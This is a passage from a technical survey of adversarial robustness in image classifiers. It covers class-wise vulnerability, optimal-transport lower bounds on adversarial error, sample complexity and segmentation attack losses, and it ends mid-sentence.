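According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), adversarial training with a large perturbation budget makes a network discard features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, because they raise the loss under attack. This would hurt classes that resemble others, which is another possible explanation for the gap in robustness between classes. The smoothness of the training labels also affects this gap. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), the two hardest classes had robust accuracies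 of 24.2% and 30.9% when all classes had equally smooth labels. Sharper labels for hard classes and smoother ones for easy classes raised both figures and slightly increased average robust accuracy.

These explanations are compatible. Cats and dogs were already the hardest classes under ordinary training, so the data seem to mostly determine how the classes rank, while the training objective strongly affects the size of the gap between them. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) shows in theory that class imbalance can also widen the gap, but CIFAR-10 is balanced.

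### Fine detail as a second predictor

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that distance to the decision boundary is not enough to characterise vulnerability. They found that images at similar distances can need very different numbers of attack steps. Whether distance is enough depends on what "vulnerable" means. The number of steps measures how hard it is to find an error, and it changes with the step size and the path. It does not affect whether an error exists within the perturbation budget.

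Their other predictor tells us more about the model. They split each image into 32 frequency bands, from broad shapes to the finest detail in band 32, and removed the bands one at a time, finest first, until the prediction changed. A model that changes its prediction early relies on fine detail, which attacks tend to alter most. On an adversarially trained network, the change came at band 9.44 on average for the most vulnerable class, which had 16.4% robust accuracy, and at band 1.06 for the least vulnerable, which had 64.8%. Comparing only two classes can't show whether reliance on fine detail also separates vulnerable images from robust ones within a class.

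### Non-robust features and adversarial bugs

A popular theory holds that attacks work by manipulating non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) argues that some attacks instead exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network.

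One paper separates features from bugs by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. All the copies should learn the features in the data, but they are unlikely to share the same blind spots. The paper takes the distance between the copies' average output on the clean image and on the attacked one, and divides it by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the copies respond as if the image had changed class, while a value near 0 indicates a bug specific to the attacked network.

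The table gives the percentage of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a value below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights around which the loss stays low.

| Training | ε = 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8 | 36.6 | 24.5 | 3.5 |

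Small perturbations mostly exploit bugs and larger ones mostly exploit features, so the type of weakness depends on the perturbation budget as well as the image. At 8/255, over a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network hardly affected its copies. However, far fewer attacks succeeded on that network than on the ordinary one, with robust accuracy at this budget of 61.6% and 0.7% respectively.

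An image attacked through a bug in one network may still be vulnerable on the others. The measure only tests whether the same perturbation affects the copies, and each copy may be vulnerable to a different one.

### Samples that survive a short attack

A sample can also look robust because the attack stopped too early. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tried to identify such samples from a short attack. The "budget" in their title is the number of PGD steps, and ε stays fixed.

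They start from L = ε‖g‖*, the largest fall in the margin that the first-order estimate allows, where g is the gradient of the true class's lead over its closest rival by logit. They then express three quantities as multiples of L:

- **Slack (λ):** the clean margin. Multiplying λ by ε gives the estimated distance to an error for this rival.
- **Shortfall (κ):** how much less the margin falls after one full step than the estimate predicted.
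- **Drift (ρ):** how much further the margin falls under PGD than after that single step.

The margin left after the attack, again as a multiple of L, is

λ + κ − 1 − ρ

and the sample survives if this is positive. Take two samples with λ = 1.5. One has no shortfall and no drift, and the other has 0.8 of each. Both end with 0.5, but the second is on a curved surface where PGD has already found much better directions than the first gradient suggested, and more steps may find better ones still.

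On one network, Huang and colleagues compared samples whose shortfall and drift nearly cancelled. When both were low, 91.7% of samples survived 200 steps of PGD, compared with 33.3% when both were high. Across 42 pretrained image networks, median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how much the survival rate fell between ten and 200 steps. The survival rate at ten steps had almost no correlation with that fall (−0.006). In one network, the survival rate fell from 60.1% to 8.4%.

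None of these quantities changes when the logits are rescaled, which is an advantage over confidence. Computing slack and shortfall requires only the clean gradient and a single step, but computing drift requires an iterative attack.

### Giving vulnerable samples more weight

Several training methods give vulnerable samples a larger share of the loss. GAIRAT, the geometry-aware method that lost almost ten points of robust accuracy when evaluators multiplied its logits by 10, counts the PGD steps k needed to misclassify a training image, out of a maximum of 10. Its weight is

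(1 + tanh(4 − k)) / 2

so an image already misclassified at the start has a weight of almost 1, one that takes five steps has 0.12, and one that takes all ten has almost none. MAIL uses a smooth function of the gap between the true class's probability and its strongest rival's. VIR, proposed by Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, uses

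α exp(−γ p_y) × KL(clean output ‖ attacked output) + β

where p_y is the true class's probability on the clean image and α, β and γ are constants. It favours images that the model finds hard and whose output the attack changes a lot, while β keeps every weight above a minimum. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
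| Standard adversarial training | 84.12 | 51.58 | 47.92 |
| GAIRAT | 83.33 | 54.91 | 32.89 |
| MAIL | 84.32 | 55.25 | 44.22 |
| VIR | 84.59 | 56.42 | 48.21 |
| TRADES | 83.56 | 52.07 | 48.32 |
| TRADES with VIR | 82.03 | 54.86 | 51.03 |

GAIRAT and MAIL do better than standard training under PGD but worse under AutoAttack, so their apparent gains come from making PGD less effective. Fakorede and colleagues think these methods give too little weight to the less vulnerable images. VIR does better than standard training under AutoAttack, but only by 0.29 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Its gain with TRADES is more convincing.

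*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *DAFA*, recommends the opposite. The researchers tracked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that networks misclassified most often. When the learning rate dropped during adversarial training, robust accuracy began to rise on these images and fall on the test set. They conclude that the network was memorising the hard images, and found that removing them improved robustness. Their method keeps the images but smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

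Both approaches can make sense, because vulnerable images differ in kind. A clear picture of a cat that resembles a dog may be worth extra attention, while a picture of an old car labelled as a truck probably isn't. A weight based only on how close an image is to being misclassified does not distinguish between them.

### The attack, the model or the data

On a given undefended network, the choice of attack seems to have little effect on how samples rank by vulnerability. Raina and Gales ranked images by the smallest perturbation that FGSM needed, then repeated this with five other attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's and one that changes only a few pixels. The rank correlations with FGSM were between 0.82 and 0.95. The set of images that survive at a fixed perturbation budget depends more on the attack, since an attack that stops early or loses its gradient can fail on many vulnerable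 images.

The perturbation that fools a model varies more between models than the set of vulnerable images does. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different perturbations of an MNIST image an attacker needs to change the predictions of most models in a pool. At ε = 0.05, a pool with varied architectures required substantially more perturbations than a pool whose models differed only in their starting weights. When they trained 20 varied models further on labels from a common teacher, the attacker needed fewer perturbations, although each model was about as easy to attack on its own as before. Adversarial training may have a similar effect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that robust classifiers with different architectures tend to be sensitive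 in the same regions of an image, unlike undefended ones, and that perturbations transfer better among the robust classifiers.

Robust models still differ in some respects. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that their predictions on clean images agree less as robustness increases. In Schwinn and colleagues' test, attacks on 43% of the images succeeded against some models but not others.

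Even the 24.2% is probably not a fixed property of CIFAR-10. One current model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. If it failed on all 2,423 images that make up the 24.2%, it would have to classify all but 206 of the other 7,577 correctly to reach that accuracy. More likely, it classifies some of the 2,423 correctly.

The experiment with cats suggests that vulnerability depends on the classification task as much as on the image, since the same images were hard when the other classes were animals and easy when they were vehicles. The training data may also matter. Schwinn and colleagues' models were all trained on CIFAR-10, a few with extra images, so their shared failures could reflect gaps in that training set. Training models on separately collected images of the same ten classes, and attacking them on the same test images, would help show how many of the shared failures come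 from the training set.

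## How the data distribution limits and changes robustness

If two samples from different classes lie close enough together, no classifier can withstand attacks on both. Suppose an attacker can move any picture a distance of up to ε, and a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are at most 2ε apart. The attacker can turn either one into the picture halfway between them, and the classifier can give that picture only one label. It therefore gets the cat or the dog wrong, whatever its architecture, training or loss. Counting such pairs gives a lower bound on the adversarial zero-one risk of every possible classifier.

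### Matching samples that share a reachable point

In a one-dimensional example, class A has samples at 0, 3, 10 and 20, and class B has samples at 1.5, 4.5, 8.5 and 11.5. With ε = 1, two samples of different classes conflict if they are at most 2 apart. The five conflicting pairs are 0 and 1.5, 1.5 and 3, 3 and 4.5, 8.5 and 10, and 10 and 11.5.

Seven of the eight samples have a conflict, but a classifier can still get some of those seven right under attack. The minimum number of errors depends on how many conflicting pairs can be formed when each sample appears in at most one pair. Here the maximum is three, for example 0 with 1.5, 3 with 4.5, and 10 with 8.5. The classifier makes at least one error in each pair, so its error rate under attack is at least 3/8, or 37.5%. It can reach this limit by allowing errors on the samples at 1.5, 3 and 10 and assigning every point within 1 of the other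 five to the correct class. Without an attacker, a classifier could get all eight right.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that some classifier always reaches this kind of limit when there are two equally likely classes. Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. In their version, moving a unit of mass from class A to class B costs nothing if the two points share a reachable point, and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest possible total cost, then

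lowest adversarial error = (1 − C) / 2

C is the share of each class that must stay unmatched. In the example, C is 1/4, which again gives 37.5%. For a finite set of samples, the theorem is essentially a classical result about matchings in graphs, but it also covers continuous distributions under mild conditions. A classifier that reaches the limit is called an adversarial Bayes classifier, and there may be more than one. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to bound the error of the best classifier under attack.

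### The lowest possible cross-entropy

The limit changes with the loss. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, draw a conflict graph, with a node for each sample and a line between each pair in conflict. Let q be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to a sample's true class anywhere within the budget. If samples u and v conflict, the classifier has to divide its probability between their classes at the shared point, so

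q_u + q_v ≤ 1

Any set of values between 0 and 1 that satisfies this for every conflict can be achieved by some classifier. The lowest adversarial cross-entropy is therefore the smallest average of −log q under these constraints. Finding it is a convex problem that a computer can solve exactly.

In the eight-sample example, the best values are 1/2 for the samples at 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The sample at 10 gets 1/3, its neighbours at 8.5 and 11.5 get 2/3, and the sample at 20 gets 1. The average cross-entropy is 0.585. A classifier that gave three samples a value of 0, as the best zero-one classifier can, would have an infinite cross-entropy.

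The attacker's best strategy can also change with the loss. Always moving the sample at 10 towards 8.5 causes the most errors possible, which is one among the samples at 8.5, 10 and 11.5. But no other sample then competes with the one at 11.5, and the lowest total cross-entropy a classifier can achieve on the three samples is 1.39. If the attacker instead moves the sample at 10 towards each neighbour half of the time, this minimum rises to 1.91. The mixed strategy still forces one error, so it is optimal for both losses, while always moving towards 8.5 is optimal only for the zero-one loss.

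For two classes, a classifier that is optimal for cross-entropy can be turned into one that is optimal for the zero-one loss by predicting the more probable class and breaking every tie in favour of the same class. In the example, this gives three errors, as before.

### More than two classes

With three classes, considering pairs of samples is not enough. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) also requires that the values of q add up to at most 1 in every group of samples from different classes that all share a reachable point. Maximising the average of q under these constraints is a linear program, and the lowest possible error is one minus that maximum.

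Suppose three equally likely samples, one per class, form a triangle with equal sides. Under an ℓ2 budget, each pair shares a reachable point if the sides are at most 2ε long, but all three share one only if the sides are at most 1.73ε long. In the second case, the classifier can keep just one sample and its error is 2/3. If the sides are between 1.73ε and 2ε long, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes at each shared point gets every sample right half of the time. Its error is 1/2, whereas a classifier without randomness still loses two samples out of three. With two classes, randomness never helps in this way. (Nor does the gap arise under an ℓ∞ budget, because the reachable sets are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always have a point in common.)

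On real images, these larger groups hardly mattered at the budgets Dai and colleagues could test. At an ℓ2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, they found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but adding the constraints from these groups did not change the lower bound.

### The limits for real images

On standard image datasets, the lowest possible error under attack is far below the error of any trained model. Bhagoji and colleagues compared two classes at a time under the ℓ∞ norm and found that this minimum was almost always zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until the budget reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. On CIFAR-10 it was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.

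Using 5,000 training images per class and the ℓ2 norm, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) found that the lowest achievable cross-entropy stayed at zero up to a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10, where the benchmark budget is 0.5. Yet in the 2019 experiments, adversarial training on two CIFAR-10 classes stopped converging beyond a budget of 1.5. Between 1.5 and 4, training doesn't find a perfect classifier for those images, even though one exists.

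Dai and colleagues extended the comparison to all ten classes, using the best models on a leaderboard of certified defences. These defences come with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds on a given share of the inputs.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Lowest possible error | Error of the best certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
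| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

The last column overstates the gap somewhat, because a certified model may withstand attacks on inputs where its robustness is not certified. But models without certificates also did badly. On three CIFAR-10 classes, networks trained with TRADES could not get much below 60% error at a budget where the lower limit is close to zero. Always giving the same answer has an error of 67%.

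Trained networks come closer to the limit on cross-entropy. On two Fashion-MNIST classes with an ℓ2 budget of 4.6, adversarial training reached a loss of 0.349 on the training images, compared with a limit of 0.305. Training on the optimal probabilities as soft labels, after raising the very low ones, reduced the loss to 0.326.

In the same paper, a larger network has a measured loss of 0.387 at a budget of 5.0, which is below the limit of 0.401. If both figures come from the same images, the attack must have failed to find the highest loss. That would not be surprising, because the measurement used AutoAttack, which searches for misclassifications and is not designed to keep raising the loss after it finds one.

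All these limits apply to a particular set of training images, and a limit of zero on a sample doesn't mean the limit is zero for the whole distribution. Adding images can only create more conflicts, and in the 2021 experiments the limit on cross-entropy rose with the number of samples. The experiments also used samples from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions for which the true limit is known. The limit computed from the samples was nearly correct in two dimensions but too low in 100, because samples in high-dimensional space lie far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap.

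### Features smaller than the budget

For Gaussian classes, one can calculate the limit on robustness exactly. Suppose inputs have 100 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are centred at μ and −μ. The first coordinate of μ is 1 and the other 99 are 0.2. The 2019 paper proves that a linear classifier is optimal here, and that the best ℓ∞ attack moves each coordinate towards the other class by ε or μ_i, whichever is smaller. At ε = 0.2, the attacker can make the two classes identical in 99 of the 100 coordinates.

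| Classifier | Error on clean inputs | Error at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Best under attack | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The best classifier for clean inputs adds up many weakly predictive coordinates, while the best one under attack uses only the first coordinate. The weak coordinates are a simple case of non-robust features. More data or training would not remove this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because each classifier is already optimal for its purpose. The 2021 paper shows that the same shift of the two classes is also the best attack on cross-entropy.

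### Two ways to cut a cube

The position of the best boundary relative to the attacker's norm can matter even more. Ding and colleagues consider inputs spread evenly over a cube, with each of the d coordinates between 0 and 1. In one problem, the label depends on whether the first coordinate is above 1/2, and in another, on whether the sum of all the coordinates is above d/2. Both problems allow perfect accuracy on clean inputs, and an invertible transformation turns one into the other.

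Let d be 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and ε be 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. In the first problem, the attacker succeeds on inputs whose first coordinate is within ε of 1/2, which make up 2ε, or 6.3%, of the cube. In the second, the attacker can change every coordinate at once and shift the sum by about 96. This is six times the sum's standard deviation of √(d/12) = 16, so the attacker succeeds on almost every input.

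Ding and colleagues prove that the exposed share in the second problem is at least

1 − 1 / (4dε²)

or 91%. Their proof takes the variance of each coordinate to be 1/4, but for evenly spread values it is 1/12. The bound is still valid, and the correct variance raises it to 97%. Treating the sum as normally distributed puts the exposed share above 99.999%.

These percentages apply to a classifier that is perfect on clean inputs. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on only half of the inputs, with or without an attacker, so the lowest possible adversarial error for the second problem is at most 50%. The example shows how much robustness a classifier can lose by being perfect on clean inputs.

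### Concentration of measure

The sum is an example of a general property of high-dimensional cubes, called concentration of measure. Most of the cube's volume lies close to any surface that cuts off a sizeable part of it. In the second problem, the typical ℓ2 distance from a random input to the boundary is about 0.29 however many coordinates there are, while the cube's diagonal grows to 55 at d = 3,072.

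The general theorem says that if a set A fills a share P of the cube, and P is at least half, then the inputs within an ℓ2 distance ε of A fill at least

Φ(ε√(2π) + Φ⁻¹(P))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Suppose that there are ten equally common classes and a classifier that is perfect on clean inputs. For any one class, let A be the region of the other nine, so P = 0.9. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.994. At most 0.6% of the cube is therefore both in the chosen class and out of the attacker's reach. The class as a whole fills 10%, so the attacker succeeds on at least 94% of it, whatever the shapes of the classes.

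For inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, Ding and colleagues calculate that a budget of 0.09 is enough to reach 97%.

The argument assumes that inputs are spread evenly, which images are not. Ding and colleagues tested a case where the conclusion fails. They rounded every pixel in MNIST to 0 or 1, which hardly changes how the digits look, and trained a certified network on the result. The network had 97.65% accuracy on clean images and a proven upper bound of 3.00% on its error under attack. On the original MNIST, the same method could only prove an upper bound of 37.70%.

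Such a result is possible when every pixel is 0 or 1 and the attacker can change each one by less than 0.5. A classifier can then round the attacked image to recover the original exactly, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. Almost all of the cube of possible pixel values is empty in such a dataset, and the decision boundary can run through the empty part where the attacker can't move any image across it.

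### Changing the pixels and keeping the task

Ding and colleagues went on to change real datasets in ways that preserve what the pictures show. They trained and tested a new network on each version, with the attack applied to the changed images. (This differs from a defence that changes the pixels of an image after the attack.)

For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes pixel values away from mid-grey. A pixel with value x becomes

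1/2 + sign(2x − 1) |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2

The level p controls how far an image's pixels are pushed towards 0 and 1. A level of 2 leaves the image unchanged, and an infinite level rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. At p = 4, two pixels at 0.45 and 0.55 move to 0.34 and 0.66, so the difference between them grows from 0.1 to 0.32 while the attacker's budget stays at 8/255. For MNIST, the reverse was done by blurring the edges of the digits, which creates intermediate greys. An edge detector also turned each Fashion-MNIST picture into a black-and-white outline.

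The table shows accuracy in per cent. The MNIST attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Dataset | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (greyer) | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, rounded | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
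| MNIST, rounded | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7 | 81.2 | 65.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

Full saturation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the same networks' clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. The standard network's accuracy also dropped, which shows that rounding destroys some information. But this lost information does less to explain the gain at saturation level 8, where the standard network lost only 1.7 points and robust accuracy was still 35 points higher than on the original images.

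The robust accuracies come from PGD alone, so a stronger attack might lower them. If a network learned to round its inputs, PGD could make little use of its gradients. But the high values on the rounded datasets are attainable, because a standard network that rounded its inputs first would keep its full clean accuracy under these perturbation budgets.

Ding and colleagues also brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 images with gamma mapping, a common adjustment for exposure. Standard accuracy hardly changed, while robust accuracy varied widely. A defence's score on one collection of photographs may therefore be a poor predictor of its robustness on photographs from another camera.

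### Volume and distance as explanations

One possible explanation for the effect of saturation is that it leaves the attacker less room to change the image. A pixel at 0 can only go up and a pixel at 1 can only go down, so an image whose pixels are all 0 or 1 allows half the range of changes in each coordinate. Compounded over 3,072 coordinates, this makes the volume of permitted changes about 2^2988 times smaller for the rounded CIFAR-10 images than for the originals.

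To test whether a smaller volume of allowed perturbations protects an image, Ding and colleagues let the attacker leave the valid range, which makes this volume the same for every image. Robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on the rounded CIFAR-10 and from 98.1% to 96.1% on the rounded MNIST. The smaller volume evidently isn't what protects these images, because an attacker needs only one direction that works, however many don't.

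The distance between classes rose and fell with robust accuracy across the saturated datasets, but Ding and colleagues conclude that distance alone can't explain the differences in robust accuracy. They shrank the contrast of the original and rounded MNIST images until their classes were as close together, in ℓ2 distance, as those of a smoothed version. Robust accuracy was 89.6% on the smoothed images, 94.9% on the shrunken originals and 98.5% on the shrunken rounded images.

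The rounding argument explains part of what is left. In the shrunken version of rounded MNIST, pixels are at about 0.1 or 0.9. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push either kind past 0.5, so a classifier can still recover the original image. An average ℓ2 distance between images doesn't capture this, because the ℓ∞ attacker's power depends on the gap between the values each pixel can take. The argument doesn't explain robustness at intermediate levels of smoothing and saturation, where some pixels can cross 0.5 and others can't.

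Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness in *It Is All About Data*. They found evidence that several other properties matter, including the density of samples within a class and the number of input dimensions. They also observed that most of the papers study one property at a time, although changing one usually changes others, and that there is no standard way to measure the separation between classes. Ding and colleagues' experiments illustrate both problems.

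### How many samples robustness needs

Even if the distribution allows a robust classifier, the training set may be too small to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two bell-shaped classes centred at θ and −θ, where the typical coordinate of θ has size 1 and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4). A single training sample is enough for 99% accuracy on clean inputs, provided that σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4). For 99% robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed budget, a simple averaging rule needs a number of samples proportional to

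ε²√d

and Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples, the expected robust accuracy of any method is close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. The learner flips the sign of the samples from the second class, then averages all n samples to get the weights w. Each weight has an error of about σ/√n. On clean inputs these errors largely cancel, and the average margin is about d. The attacker lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, where the errors don't cancel. When the errors dominate the weights, that sum is about dσ/√n. The attack fails if εdσ/√n is below d, so n must exceed ε²σ². Since σ² is about √d, quadrupling the number of coordinates doubles the number of samples required. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal later derived the exact lowest error for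 every n when the learner knows how θ was drawn.

The number of samples needed for robustness also depends on the shape of the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also consider inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, each agreeing with the class label slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more samples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But the extra requirement disappears if the classifier first replaces each coordinate with its sign, for the same reason that rounding works on MNIST. In their experiments, adding such a threshold to an ordinary MNIST network gave it nearly the best robustness known at the time for a budget of 0.1.

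On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all the training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. On MNIST, the gap was small, and robust test accuracy was about 90%. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with more training data well before robust accuracy did. These results fit the theory, but they can't show that more data would close the gap on CIFAR-10.

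Some of the additional data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the adversarial risk into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. Only the accuracy part depends on labels, so a learner can estimate the stability part from unlabelled inputs. In their theory, enough unlabelled data make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning. Their method also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

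*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for the same two kinds of distribution, more data can increase the difference between adversarially trained and standard models in their error on clean inputs. In the example with 99 weak coordinates, a standard learner with unlimited data approaches a clean error of 1.3%, and a robust one approaches 15.9%. With very little data both do badly, so the gap can start small and grow even while the robust learner becomes more robust.

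### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Randomly chosen pixels almost always look like noise, so recognisable pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. A common simplification is that these pictures lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Training on them may do little to determine how a classifier behaves away from that surface.

For example, suppose a linear classifier takes inputs with d = 3,072 coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the rest are always 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a multiple of the input, so training changes only the first weight. The others keep their random starting values, typically of size 1/√d, and their absolute values add up to about 44.

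Once the first weight has reached 4, the logistic loss is 0.018 and further training changes little. An ℓ∞ attacker can now reach the decision boundary with a budget of 4 / (4 + 44), or 0.083, compared with 1 if the other weights were zero. The problem doesn't show up in the training loss or the clean test error because both depend only on inputs where the other coordinates are 0.

The data do not limit robustness here, because a classifier whose other 3,071 weights are zero is both accurate and robust. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, would gradually produce this classifier. Adversarial training would also help because it uses inputs off the surface. The same argument applies to a fully connected first layer of a neural network if the data lie on a flat surface. A curved surface changes direction from place to place, so training on data from it constrains more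 of the weights.

Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues propose in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (2022) that something similar happens in deep networks. Large regions of the input space contain no training data, and networks have enough spare parameters to place the decision boundary there in many ways. These boundaries give similar accuracy on clean inputs, but some pass much closer to the data than others.

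To test this, they added noise to training images to generate unlabelled inputs around the data, and penalised large gradients at these points. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, this moved the boundary further from the data than applying the penalty without the extra points. The result supports the idea that constraining a network at points off the data helps, but the experiment doesn't measure how close real images are to a low-dimensional surface.

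Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks became more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels, but the enlargement doesn't reduce the robustness a classifier can achieve either. A classifier could average each block of copied pixels and pass the result to a network for the original images. Averaging can't increase the ℓ∞ size of a perturbation, so this classifier would be exactly as robust as the original network.

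### Telling limits of the data from failures of training

Comparing three errors can separate the possible causes of low robust accuracy: the lowest possible error on the training images, the network's error on those images under attack, and its error on test images under attack. Ding and colleagues measured the last two for networks of different widths. The table shows the corresponding robust accuracies in per cent.

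| CIFAR-10 version | Images | Narrow network | Medium network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 32.4 | 50.4 | 90.3 |
| Original | Test | 35.0 | 45.5 | 43.2 |
| Rounded | Training | 70.9 | 96.7 | 99.9 |
| Rounded | Test | 69.2 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

On the original images, the narrow network fails even on its training data. At this budget, an attack could turn two images of different classes into the same image only if no pixel value differed by more than 16/255, or 0.063. Ding and colleagues note that the largest pixel difference between two images is nearly always close to 1. The lowest possible error on the training images is therefore at or near zero, and the narrow network's 67.6% error is a failure of capacity or optimisation. The wide network fits most of the training images under attack but still fails on more than half of the test images. This is a failure of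 generalisation, as Schmidt and colleagues' theory would predict for too small a training set.

The limit for the whole distribution of such pictures remains unknown, because a finite sample can hide conflicts, but human vision provides indirect evidence. If people can still recognise a CIFAR-10 picture after any change of 8/255, as the benchmark's designers intended, then human vision is itself a classifier with a low adversarial error, and the lowest possible error can't be higher than that. Ambiguous and mislabelled pictures would then account for only part of the 26% of test images on which the leading RobustBench model fails, and better training or more data could correct most of the remaining failures.

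## Attacks that share one budget over many predictions

When every input has its own budget, replacing a loss with a strictly increasing function of it leaves the best perturbation unchanged. This no longer holds when many predictions share one perturbation or one total budget. The attacker has to choose which predictions to change, and the shape of the loss determines how much each change adds to the attack objective.

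Suppose one perturbation affects three predictions in a two-class problem, and the true classes have predicted probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. The attacker can either lower the first probability to 0.001 or lower the other two to 0.4. The first option raises the total cross-entropy by 4.61 but causes no new errors, because that prediction was already wrong. The second raises it by only 0.81 but causes two errors. An attacker who maximises the total of −p_y picks the second option, because it gains 0.40 from that option and only 0.10 from the first.

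### One image, thousands of pixels

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel of an image, often 100,000 pixels or more. The attacker uses a single perturbation of the image to make as many of these predictions wrong as possible. The obvious approach is to run PGD on the sum of the pixels' cross-entropies.

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains why maximizing the summed cross-entropy works badly. Each pixel's contribution to the gradient contains the loss factor p − e_y, whose length is between 1 and 1.42 times 1 − p_y, so it grows as the true class becomes less likely. If their logits are equally sensitive to the input, a pixel with p_y = 0.01, which is already wrong, contributes roughly ten times as much to the gradient as one with p_y = 0.9. Cross-entropy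 also has no upper limit, so the attack can keep increasing the sum by raising the loss on pixels that are already wrong.

They propose two replacements for cross-entropy. The first, masked cross-entropy, includes only the pixels that the model still classifies correctly. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the one-hot label. It never exceeds log 2, and its gradient goes to zero as p_y, the probability of the labelled class, approaches 0. The divergence depends only on p_y and falls as p_y rises, so on a single prediction it would have the same maximiser as cross-entropy. Its advantage therefore comes entirely from how it weights the pixels relative to each other.

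The choice of attack loss also depends on how success is measured. Segmentation researchers often report mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the number of pixels correctly assigned to each class by the number that belong to it or are assigned to it, then averages over classes. Every class counts equally, so an attacker gains more per pixel from rare classes. Croce and colleagues therefore also tried dividing each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels in its class. On one adversarially trained model at 12/255, this lowered mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the unweighted version, but left pixel accuracy higher, at 36.9% compared with 31.5%.

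### The Tsallis loss

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, make the weighting adjustable. For a pixel whose true class has probability p, their loss is

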